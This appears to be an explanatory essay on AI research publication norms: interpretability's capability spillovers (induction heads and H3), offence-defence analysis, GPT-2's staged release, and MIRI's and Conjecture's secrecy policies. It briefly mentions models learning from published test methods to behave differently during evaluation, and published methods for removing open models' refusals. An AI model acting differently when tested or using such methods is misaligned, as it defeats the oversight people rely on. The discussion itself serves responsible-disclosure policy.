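Self-assessment is hardest when the harm depends on what other people will do with an idea later. The main example is mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of computations inside a neural network. Papers in this field often leave the model unchanged, so there may be no before-and-after difference to measure. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, conclude that no general rule works and that authors must weigh each project's likely benefit to alignment against its likely contribution to capabilities.

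Most of the reasons to publish concern the research community. Alignment is probably hard enough that many people will need to combine partial solutions. Newcomers without contacts can't read documents that circulate privately, and academics need publications for their careers. Authors also check their findings more carefully when they expect strangers to read them.

However, Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability could raise capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it work better, though they knew of no case where this had happened. A finding might inspire someone to design a better network. Interpretability tools might also let engineers see sooner whether a change in training had the effect they wanted, so they could run more experiments in the same time.

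The lack of harm so far does not reassure them much. They suspect that interpretability becomes useful for capabilities and for alignment at about the same rate, so the research may have been harmless only because the tools are still poor. They also expect a few findings to have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

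Hobbhahn and Chan recommend matching the audience to the risk. Authors can send a private document to a few trusted colleagues, post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, release a public preprint, or submit to a major conference. Further evidence for a known finding carries very little risk, and techniques that only detect something inside a model usually carry less risk than a fundamental insight into how networks work. The two advise authors who are unsure to ask someone more senior. Of the four options, only the private document gives real control over who reads the work, and Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that a forum post can go viral.

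Far more researchers work on capabilities than on safety, and the people who replied disagreed about what this implies for publishing. One argued that publishing helps safety progress relative to capabilities, because it helps a small field a great deal and a large field hardly at all. A commenter on a later forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, concluded the opposite, that most findings will end up being used for capabilities because gains there are easier to achieve and more people are looking for them. Another participant answered that if capability researchers already have many ways to make progress, one more may not help them, whereas alignment researchers with no workable approach would gain a lot from finding one. This seems right for ordinary findings, but it does not hold for insights that capability researchers could not easily have reached by trial and error,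 which are the findings Hobbhahn and Chan worry about.

One contributor doubted that authors could ever tell the two uses apart. The contributor hoped to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that roughly matched GPT-2. In the contributor's view, alignment needs that depth of understanding, but anyone who had it could also improve current designs enormously, because engineers found them largely by guesswork. Physicists could not have divided quantum mechanics into one part for reactors and another for bombs. The field might not learn which use a finding favoured until years after publication. MIRI's case for secrecy rests on a similar claim, that researchers cannot foresee how their findings will be used. If that is true, a reviewer who examines interpretability papers one at a time is mostly guessing about their later use.

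Secrecy limits how many people can improve a tool. Another participant compared interpretability software to cars and programming libraries, which improved through thousands of small changes by their users. The participant admitted that open development would probably raise capabilities too, but thought a world where capabilities were six months further ahead and everyone could look inside their models would still be better than one without the tools. The six months is a guess, and someone who feared a longer acceleration could accept the reasoning and still keep the tools private.

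Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who strongly favours publication, thinks that choosing what to study matters more than choosing what to release. Before publishing, he would still ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Unlike most questions about later use, this is one an author can answer about a finished paper. A finding that improves understanding and also gives someone the idea for a better model would pass this test.

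### Induction heads and H3

People often cite one case as proof that this happens. It begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that draw on earlier text. One kind, the induction head, continues patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records which token (word or piece of a word) came before each token.

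Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. They analysed 34 models. Disabling induction heads in small models sharply reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Their motive was safety, since understanding the structures behind a model's outputs may help people deal with its problems more systematically.

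Less than ten months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) presented H3, a new language-model layer, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They wanted to improve state space models, which carry a running summary of the text. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, N, while H3's grows roughly as N log N. Existing state space models scaled similarly but predicted language less well, and Fu and colleagues used two artificial tasks to find out why. The "induction head" task requires a model to recall which token followed a special marker, and associative recall requires it to remember which value belonged to which key. Fu and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues for the claim that such skills account for most in-context learning.

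Two older designs, S4D and GSS, did badly on the tasks. H3 can remember the tokens that follow a given event and compare tokens across the text, which the older designs lacked ways to do. The right-hand column below gives perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
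| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention only (Transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

The safety paper influenced Fu and colleagues, who took one of their tasks from its central idea and, according to Hobbhahn and Chan, confirmed that the induction-heads work was a core motivation. The benefit shows in perplexity, where H3 trails the Transformer by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.4 for GSS.

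Induction heads contributed much less to H3's best-known result. With two attention layers added, H3 beats the Transformer by 1.0 point and GSS beats it by 0.8, even though GSS alone nearly fails the induction task. H3's new layer therefore accounts for only 0.2 points of the lead. The models were small, with about 125 million parameters. Fu and colleagues also drew on linear attention, an earlier variant of attention that takes less computation, and much of H3's speed comes from a separate algorithm that makes better use of the hardware. They could have tested models on recall without any interpretability research, but nobody knows whether they would have thought to.

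*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as a real-world example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It adds Hyena, a later design that built on H3 and drew on the induction-heads paper. A commenter who appears to be Chan replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction, because researchers had credited interpretability with advances before and, as far as this commenter knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. The commenter did not conclude that everything was safe to publish, because so few advances last that each case is weak evidence, and one that did last could have a very large effect.

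### Use in newer models

Interpretability has since had clearer practical successes, though not always from the most systematic work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". The examples are attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a great deal of attention whatever their meaning, and unusually large values inside models. Much of that study was an informal mix of analysis, intuition, and trial and error. This fits the pattern of H3, where engineers took a clue about how models work and experimented until something improved.

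Safety applications have been slower to benefit. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues wrote in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that many findings remain underused in medical AI and autonomous systems because the people responsible cannot certify that the findings are valid. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same model behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

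An engineer who wants a better model can use a finding that is only partly right, because the next training run will show whether the change helped. Someone who wants to certify a medical system needs the explanation itself to be correct. Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence about large models, which was enough to inspire a new layer but not to certify anything. An early, uncertain interpretability result may therefore help capabilities before it helps safety, even if it eventually helps safety more.

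## Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

An early result can help attackers long before it helps defenders. A fraudster can try a published method the same day, while the people he targets may need months to prepare. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that decide whether attackers or defenders gain more. They borrow the idea of an offence-defence balance from international relations, where it means how easy a weapon makes it to attack compared with how easy it is to defend against, and apply it to a piece of knowledge. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the economic and scientific benefits of publishing, so a result that helps attackers on balance may still be worth releasing.

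### What attackers gain

Publication doesn't help attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway, a situation Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers may discover it themselves or get it from each other. A government that employs good AI researchers may not need the paper, but most wrongdoers have less talent and computing power, and a reviewer should consider both kinds of attacker.

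Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise five groups could each publish something harmful because the other four might. If a group knows a competitor will publish next week, waiting under this rule would protect nobody and lose the group its credit, but groups are rarely that certain.

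Attackers can use published research only if they read and understand it, and they may also need money or skills that the paper does not supply. But some defensive knowledge helps attackers directly. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, to study how to detect them. When they removed the articles that their detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the researchers trained the detector on many new examples. An attacker with the detector could filter articles in the same way.

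Publication therefore helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where people are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. They draw this as a curve, but a simple formula gives the same idea. Let a be the probability that an attacker could use the result once it is public, and d the probability that the attacker would have discovered it anyway. If the two are independent, publication raises the attacker's chance of having a usable result by

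g = a(1 − d)

The numbers below are invented.

| Attacker | d | a, paper only | g, paper only | a, paper and code | g, paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Criminal group | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| State agency | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Published code helps amateurs most, because a skilled group can write its own from the paper. Trained weights most help people who cannot afford to train a model themselves. If amateurs are the main worry, a reviewer can release the paper and withhold the code, but this does little to stop a state agency.

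### Whether defenders can find and spread a fix

Publication also helps defenders only if it tells them something they would not have learned anyway. Large technology companies often have to prepare the defences, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that these companies employ many AI researchers and may be the most likely to discover a result independently. A published warning also does little to help defenders if everyone can already see how to misuse the technology.

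If the knowledge is new to defenders, its value to them depends on how many more people will start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and whether it can reach everyone at risk. A superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be fundamental to the system. A company can fix a flaw in its website for all users at once, but if a lock has a flaw, each building's owner has to replace it.

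| Published knowledge | Possible fix | How the fix spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | A patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates, or one change to a website |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replacing the master-key system | One building at a time |
| How to make a virus that resists vaccination | Possibly none | – |
| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against the bomb | – |
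| How to imitate someone's voice | Detectors, or less trust in voices | Monitoring calls, or changing people's habits |

Uranium enrichment is the clearest case for secrecy, because the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. In 2003, locksmiths called the researcher who published the master-key weakness irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where disclosure is normal. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that each field's customs reflect assumptions about how easy its problems are to fix, so other fields should be careful about adopting them.

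### Why AI may differ from software

AI researchers had adopted the customs of computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, defended releasing his team's language model by saying that, as in information security, researchers need access to such tools to expose and guard against misuse. Grover's developers argued that attackers could easily build their own model and that secrecy would not work.

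Shevlane and Dafoe answer that AI imitates things people do, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and the habit is too useful to give up. Warning people that voices may be fake does not solve the problem and may also make them distrust real calls. Software might detect the imitation, but the defender would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from examples and do not count cases.

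The argument is weaker for models that run on a provider's own servers. If someone reports a jailbreak, the provider can retrain the model, filter requests or close accounts, and the change reaches every user at once. Central fixes like this make disclosure work in software, but here they are less complete than a good patch, because a filter that stops one jailbreak may miss a reworded version.

The argument is stronger for models whose weights have been released. The developer can publish a corrected model but cannot change the copies already downloaded. People install patches for ordinary software because they are the ones at risk, whereas someone who uses a downloaded model to write fraudulent emails has every reason to keep the old version. A published method for removing that model's refusals therefore stays useful to attackers for as long as the model does, and the defence has to come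 from email providers, banks and the recipients.

A hosted model can also become downloadable without the provider's consent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. A reviewer who approves an attack paper because the provider can fix the model is also relying on the provider to keep the weights secure.

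### Reporting flaws in AI systems

In computer security, the person who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and the public later. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, cites evidence from several industries that disclosure by outsiders has improved security and made companies release patches much faster. It also warns that coordination is difficult when one flaw affects several AI systems. Suppose a jailbreak works on two hosted models and one with public weights. The two providers may need a week to fix their models, but waiting will not fix the copies of the third that people have already downloaded, so the researcher has no obvious date to publish.

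Sometimes a researcher who finds a weakness has nobody to report it to who could fix it. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, where the weakness is in human vision. The researcher could warn people who work on detection, but anyone can claim to do that, and checking the claims takes time and invites complaints about gatekeeping. It is also hard to find the right people without announcing that the technology exists.

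A newer concern involves the model being tested rather than a human attacker. Developers collect training data from public text, which includes papers about tests and monitoring, so a later model might learn how people intend to test it and behave differently during the test. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing a method but keeping the test questions off the open web, although this also makes the results harder to check.

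### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI tried partial disclosure in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It announced the model in February but withheld the full version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled in a review of that year that OpenAI did so because people might use the model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI then released larger versions in stages.

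| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the intervals between releases gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Four research organisations studied the full model before its release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text, which scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. OpenAI said the small increase over the 774-million version made it more inclined to release the full model. Releasing the models in stages helped here because OpenAI could compare the full model with one the public already had.

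A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for use on its own. For example, suppose that a model wrote 1% of a million articles and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of the generated articles and 95% of the genuine ones. It would flag 9,500 generated articles and 49,500 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged articles would be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It released the detector anyway to help research, while admitting that adversaries could use it to evade detection.

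OpenAI reported no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused by November, but this does not show that delaying the release prevented misuse. GPT-2 may not have been very useful to criminals, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

The delay also depended on what other groups did. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations difficult because they involved confidential systems and it often didn't know whom to contact. According to CSET, Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to it and others. Two master's students at Brown University did publish a version, to show that holding back the model was futile. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule partly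 to complete the experiment. The last stage therefore protected very little, though Leahy's decision shows that researchers can sometimes be persuaded not to release a model even when no rule forbids it.

Outside researchers who study a model before its release also depend on the developer for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets access. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing it over an unflattering result.

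### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

OpenAI also worked with Partnership on AI on publication norms. Partnership on AI met with researchers and others over two years, and its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations.

| Who | Recommendation | When |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report the paper's contribution and purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power used | In every paper, even if nobody asks |
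| Researchers | Make discussion of consequences normal, for instance in seminars | Throughout the project |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences | From the first ideas onwards |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify harms | Whenever someone does |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors have considered consequences | During peer review |
| Conferences and journals | Have a separate group of experts assess risky papers | Before publication |

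Reporting how much computing power the work used helps a reviewer estimate which attackers have the resources to reproduce it. Partnership on AI expects that conferences will rarely need to withhold a paper if research leaders review projects early. Conferences are poorly placed to withhold papers anyway, because AI researchers often post their work online without waiting for peer review.

In conference review, ordinary reviewers judge whether authors have thought seriously about harm, while the expert group decides what to do about it and can ask for redactions, a staged release or restricted access to code. Partnership on AI warns the expert group not to rely only on the risks that authors list, because authors would learn to hide them. Its proposals could also backfire if a published discussion of misuse gives attackers ideas, or if reviewers become careless because they believe they have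 found every risk.

For small advances, Partnership on AI lets authors cite someone else's discussion of the risks and concentrate on what their own paper adds. Shevlane and Dafoe want authors to consider the whole family of methods likely to follow. For example, critics of OpenAI had said that GPT-2 was too hard to direct for disinformation, but later models that accepted a headline as input had already begun to overcome this. Partnership on AI accepts that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and leaves such cases to the expert group, which works only if someone notices and refers them.

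Such a group may also have little power. Partnership on AI cites the US advisory board on biosecurity, which recommended removing parts of some research and then reversed its decision after the authors revised the manuscript. Nobody found out whether the authors would have followed the original recommendation.

### The case for openness

Partnership on AI considers it responsible to publish most research as widely as possible. According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 because it made the work harder to replicate and verify. Some also suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity.

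Openness can also produce better defences. Legal scholar Peter Swire, whom Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, argues that publishing software code usually helps defenders, because its flaws are hard to keep secret and other programmers can repair them. By contrast, an army does not publish the location of its landmines, because outsiders have little to teach it. Safety research is usually closer to the software case, since many people outside the large laboratories can improve a test or a defence. However, a paper that details one company's security is closer to the landmine case.

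Restrictions are hardest on people without a post at a large laboratory. Someone has to vet each request for access, and a well-known institution is easier to vet than a student. Partnership on AI also worries that small organisations could not afford an elaborate review if it became standard. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that outsiders benefit from public models because they can adapt them to languages with little written text.

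Secrecy also makes laboratories less accountable, because outsiders learn about their work partly through publications. Outsiders also have difficulty telling when a laboratory is using safety as a pretext for protecting intellectual property. Partnership on AI suggests that authors disclose their funding in more detail and report any changes their company made to the paper, though it does not know how anyone would enforce this. A company could also state which harm it fears and what would have to change before it published. If that change came and the company still withheld the work, outsiders would have good reason to suspect a commercial motive.

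## Nondisclosure by default at MIRI and Conjecture

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stopped sharing most of its work in November 2018. A company may withhold safety research to protect a product, but MIRI had no product and is funded by donations. At the time, its researchers worked mainly on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Nate Soares (2018), writing as MIRI's executive director, explained in *2018 Update* that most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

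This reversed the usual default in machine learning. It also set a stricter test for release, since a result usually had to be more than harmless. Axios's *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first prominent group to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would give other researchers data about the consequences.

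### Why MIRI stopped sharing by default

Soares describes the aim of MIRI's research as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example is infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today can avoid that confusion because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts. MIRI wanted the same clarity about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a task. In 2017 it also began building software to test new foundations for AI, which it hoped would be easier to understand and align than neural networks.

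Soares could not tell whether success would also help people build more capable AI, and he used two analogies to explain why. The first is interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, and the errors can be larger than the user assumes. Interval arithmetic instead keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This method guarantees a limit on the error but does not make calculations faster, so discovering it does not help anyone train a more powerful model.

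The people who developed machine learning relied on probability theory, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms, even though it can't recognise a cat in a photograph and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it.

MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, so that AI developers would adopt them, but spreading them might do more harm than good if they were like probability theory. Soares thought it very hard to tell which kind a new insight was, because the ideas that follow from it may take five or ten years to appear. He therefore favoured delaying disclosure, possibly for a very long time. He accepted that this argument is weaker if human-level AI is close, since a new theory would have little time to influence its design. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close human-level AI was,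 and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was close.

Delay helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. Suppose that an insight has a 10% chance of being like probability theory, and that publishing it does 50 units of harm in that case and 10 units of good otherwise. Publishing at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Now suppose that MIRI waits until it knows which kind of insight it has, and that the delay costs 30% of the benefit. It publishes only if the insight is harmless, for an expected value of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. If it learns nothing and publishes anyway, the value is 6.3 − 5 = 1.3, so it would have done better not to wait. More generally, let q be the chance that the insight is harmful, H the harm, B the benefit and c the share of the benefit that delay costs. Waiting for a definite answer is better than publishing at once when

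qH > (1 − q)cB

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what MIRI was relying on. A small group that is not trying to build powerful models may struggle to discover how others could use its ideas to build them.

Soares also thought that secrecy would help people think. Many MIRI researchers avoided ideas whose consequences for capabilities they had not yet worked out, and working them out took a lot of effort. Researchers reported that they could think more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside the group without a long approval process. Soares argued that people who look only for ideas they can share with everyone will ignore many that are only probably safe, and that the important ideas may be among them.

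The evidence for this is what the researchers, including Soares, said about themselves. Closed retreats may also have gone well for reasons unrelated to secrecy. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) says that research retreats seem to produce unusually good conversations, and attributes much of the retreats' energy to their being short and out of the ordinary.

Nondisclosure by default delayed the review of harm, whereas Partnership on AI and Lewis and colleagues want it early. A MIRI researcher could discuss an idea with colleagues and wait to consider its dangers until someone wanted to release it, which is safe only if the colleagues can keep the idea secret.

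Soares also had a more ordinary reason, which was that explaining half-formed ideas takes time. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the essentials in a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations. MIRI had published logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, after anxiously checking that it was not dangerous, but machine-learning researchers had no practical use for it. If outsiders can't use MIRI's early ideas, though, publishing them should do little good or harm. The ideas would have to become useful much later for this reason to fit with the fear of helping capabilities.

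### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares conceded five costs:

1. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge how well they worked with its staff.
2. Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.
3. Visitors and outside scientists would give it less useful feedback.
4. Donors would have less evidence that its work deserved support.
5. Keeping secrets would take administrative effort and strain relations with other people.

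He expected the drawbacks to be substantial. He hoped to offset part of the first through workshops, internships and other recruitment, was not very worried about the second, and thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the rest. He also accepted that releasing results late gives others less time to build on them and makes duplicated work more likely. He still expected MIRI's research to speed up significantly on balance.

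The rule allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI to study inner alignment, which concerns whether the goals a model acquires in training match the ones its developers trained it for. He wanted to collaborate with other safety and machine-learning researchers, so he and MIRI agreed that his work could stay public by default. He still checked each result for possible harm and would publish anything he did not think posed a meaningful risk. In 2020 he published a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Hubinger now heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, which decides case by case what to publish.

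One commenter replying to Hubinger's announcement defended MIRI's rule. The commenter wrote that a research programme should be public, without much bureaucracy, if everyone working on it thinks it obviously should be. The default was meant for researchers with a lingering doubt, who would otherwise feel pressure to decide too early. The commenter also warned that machine learning rewards publication so strongly that people will often call something obviously safe when the evidence doesn't justify it. Another participant advised people not to accept secrets lightly, because someone who knows a secret may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders and can't always tell them the real reasons for an opinion.

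### What became of the secret research

By December 2019 MIRI thought the research it had begun in 2017 was making steady progress, but it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Some staff tried to rescue the research, some moved to other experiments and some left.

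MIRI kept most of its other research internal by default. The work it published in 2020 included Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without fixing in advance the boundary between the agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one is considering. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

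In 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy and communication over research, because it doubted that alignment research could succeed in time and had found the public and politicians more receptive than it expected. According to *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, its main project that year was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. MIRI's governance researchers also drafted an international agreement to halt the development of such AI. MIRI continued a small amount of technical alignment research.

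MIRI's output in 2026 has been similar. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), which introduces a MIRI channel for AI news and analysis, mentions six new papers on technical governance for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. In August and September, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published posts on subjects such as how to verify what people use computing power for. MIRI also maintains a memo of Chinese government statements about global AI governance.

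All this publishing is compatible with the 2018 rule. A draft treaty is useful only if politicians can read it, so releasing it has a specific safety benefit. It is unclear whether MIRI has formally ended the rule for technical research.

The failure of MIRI's 2017 projects is weak evidence against nondisclosure by default. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Outside critics might have found a flaw sooner, but ambitious research often fails in public too, and nobody ran the same projects openly for comparison. The lack of any known harm is equally weak evidence in favour of the rule, because ideas that failed at their intended purpose may have contained nothing that a capabilities researcher could use.

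Soares's prediction that secrecy would speed up the work looks worse, since in 2020 he gave slow progress as part of his reason for losing hope. The work might have gone even more slowly in public, but any speed MIRI gained from secrecy was not enough.

The forecast about donors took longer to come true. In 2020 MIRI received about $6.4 million, mostly from one large funder, and it did not need a fundraiser for six years. When it appealed to the public in 2025, one reader objected that withholding most of its work might suit large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from everyone else. The reader asked MIRI to list its past outputs and their costs, giving at least the type of project and the hours spent when the details were too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI published no complete list because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying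 each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

MIRI's test for release makes failures like this especially hard to learn from. A method that doesn't work rarely has a specific safety benefit, so nobody has much reason to release it. But other researchers could save years if they knew what MIRI had tried and why it failed. Clark had hoped for data about the consequences of secrecy, but much of it would be in the research MIRI kept to itself.

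### Conjecture's three tiers

The alignment company Conjecture set out more detailed rules in *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which divides its projects into three disclosure tiers. The company's chief executive was then Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his replication of GPT-2.

| Tier | Who may know | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, who may include outsiders | Members may discuss only approved details with anyone else |
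| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other organisation | Nobody may publish the information in a paper or on a public forum |
| Public | Everyone | Staff should still use discretion |

Conjecture prefers to assign a tier to a whole project or code repository, since people find it hard to keep track of separate ideas. It also advises staff to avoid the private tier where possible, because it is often unclear who belongs to a group.

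Every secret or private project has an access document, which lists the people or groups who know about it and any details they may discuss more widely. An infohazard coordinator has access to every project. Leahy held this role, with three colleagues in line to succeed him. Anyone on a secret project can propose a new member, and the others can object. The coordinator settles any objection and can veto a new member even if everyone else agrees.

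The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of human-level AI. Conjecture gives five examples of what staff should presume to be hazardous:

1. code that trains networks faster;
2. a new technique that does so;
3. a specific new theory that leads to such techniques;
4. the fact that Conjecture has used an already published technique to train networks faster;
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

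In the last two cases the technique is already public, but Conjecture's interest could draw attention to it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The list does not cover the other two harms that safety research can do. A new way to make a model help with a cyberattack would fall outside the policy if it did not advance capabilities, and so would many details of a company's security. Conjecture left open the possibility of extending the policy later.

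Conjecture says that any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret, even if it doesn't match one of the examples. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. But Conjecture lets staff freely discuss ideas that would help alignment and have only a very small chance of raising capabilities.

Conjecture also advises staff on specific situations. If someone at an informal gathering mentions an idea closely related to a secret project, an employee can listen but must not discuss the project without going through the approval process, even if they may never get another chance to talk to that person. Employees who let something slip should tell the project leader and coordinator before going back to the people who heard it. Conjecture also tells staff to share online documents without their editing history and not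 to brag to romantic partners.

Conjecture expected secrecy to be stressful. Most of its staff were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues, and much of their conversation was about work. It considered giving people at least one project that was not secret, or letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret one, but guaranteed neither. Soares had found that researchers talked more freely in private. But Conjecture also kept projects secret between colleagues, so an employee might have nobody to talk to about their work outside a small project. Under a similar rule attributed to MIRI, researchers should not ask each other what they were working on. One critic said that this hid only who had a secret project, and that nobody could derive much of an AI insight from knowing that.

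### How well can people keep secrets?

Conjecture justifies its tiers with a short calculation. If each of n people keeps a secret with probability p, and one person's behaviour does not affect another's, they all keep it with probability

P = pⁿ

Conjecture correctly gives results of 74%, 21% and 4% for 30 people when p is 99%, 95% and 90%. The table also includes smaller groups.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
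|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Conjecture gives no evidence for any particular value of p, and the result depends heavily on it. Leaks may also be correlated. If people tend to leak for the same reasons, such as a confusing rule or a quarrel that divides the company, the chance that everyone keeps the secret is higher than the formula gives.

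Conjecture points out that secrets become harder to keep over time. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret for one year, the chance that 30 people all keep it for ten years is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. This matters for MIRI, which was prepared to keep results secret for a very long time.

Dividing people into separate projects limits what each leak can reveal, though it does not necessarily make a leak less likely. Suppose that 30 people work on six secrets and each has a 95% chance of leaking nothing. The chance that none of them leaks is 21%, whether everyone knows all six secrets or each person knows only one. But if everyone knows everything and a leaker reveals it all, the company loses 4.7 secrets on average. If each person knows only one secret, with five people per secret, it loses about 1.4. These figures leave out the coordinator, who knows all six secrets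 and could reveal them.

### Releasing a secret at Conjecture

Conjecture made it much easier to create a secret than to release one. A secret project becomes public in two steps:

1. Every member of the project and the coordinator must agree to make it private.
2. Every member must then agree to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve.

Conjecture had not confirmed who the outsiders would be when it published the policy. It named Yudkowsky, Hubinger and two other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, as examples. It did not define "strong majority".

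The formula for keeping secrets also applies to unanimous consent. If each member of a project would agree to a release with probability 95%, and they decide independently, five members all agree 77% of the time and 30 members only 21% of the time. Colleagues who discuss the decision will probably agree more often than that, but a large project is still harder to release than a small one. A commenter noticed this and suggested that the number of votes required should grow more slowly than the group. Like any committee veto, Conjecture's rule makes it less likely that a project is wrongly released but more likely that one is wrongly withheld.

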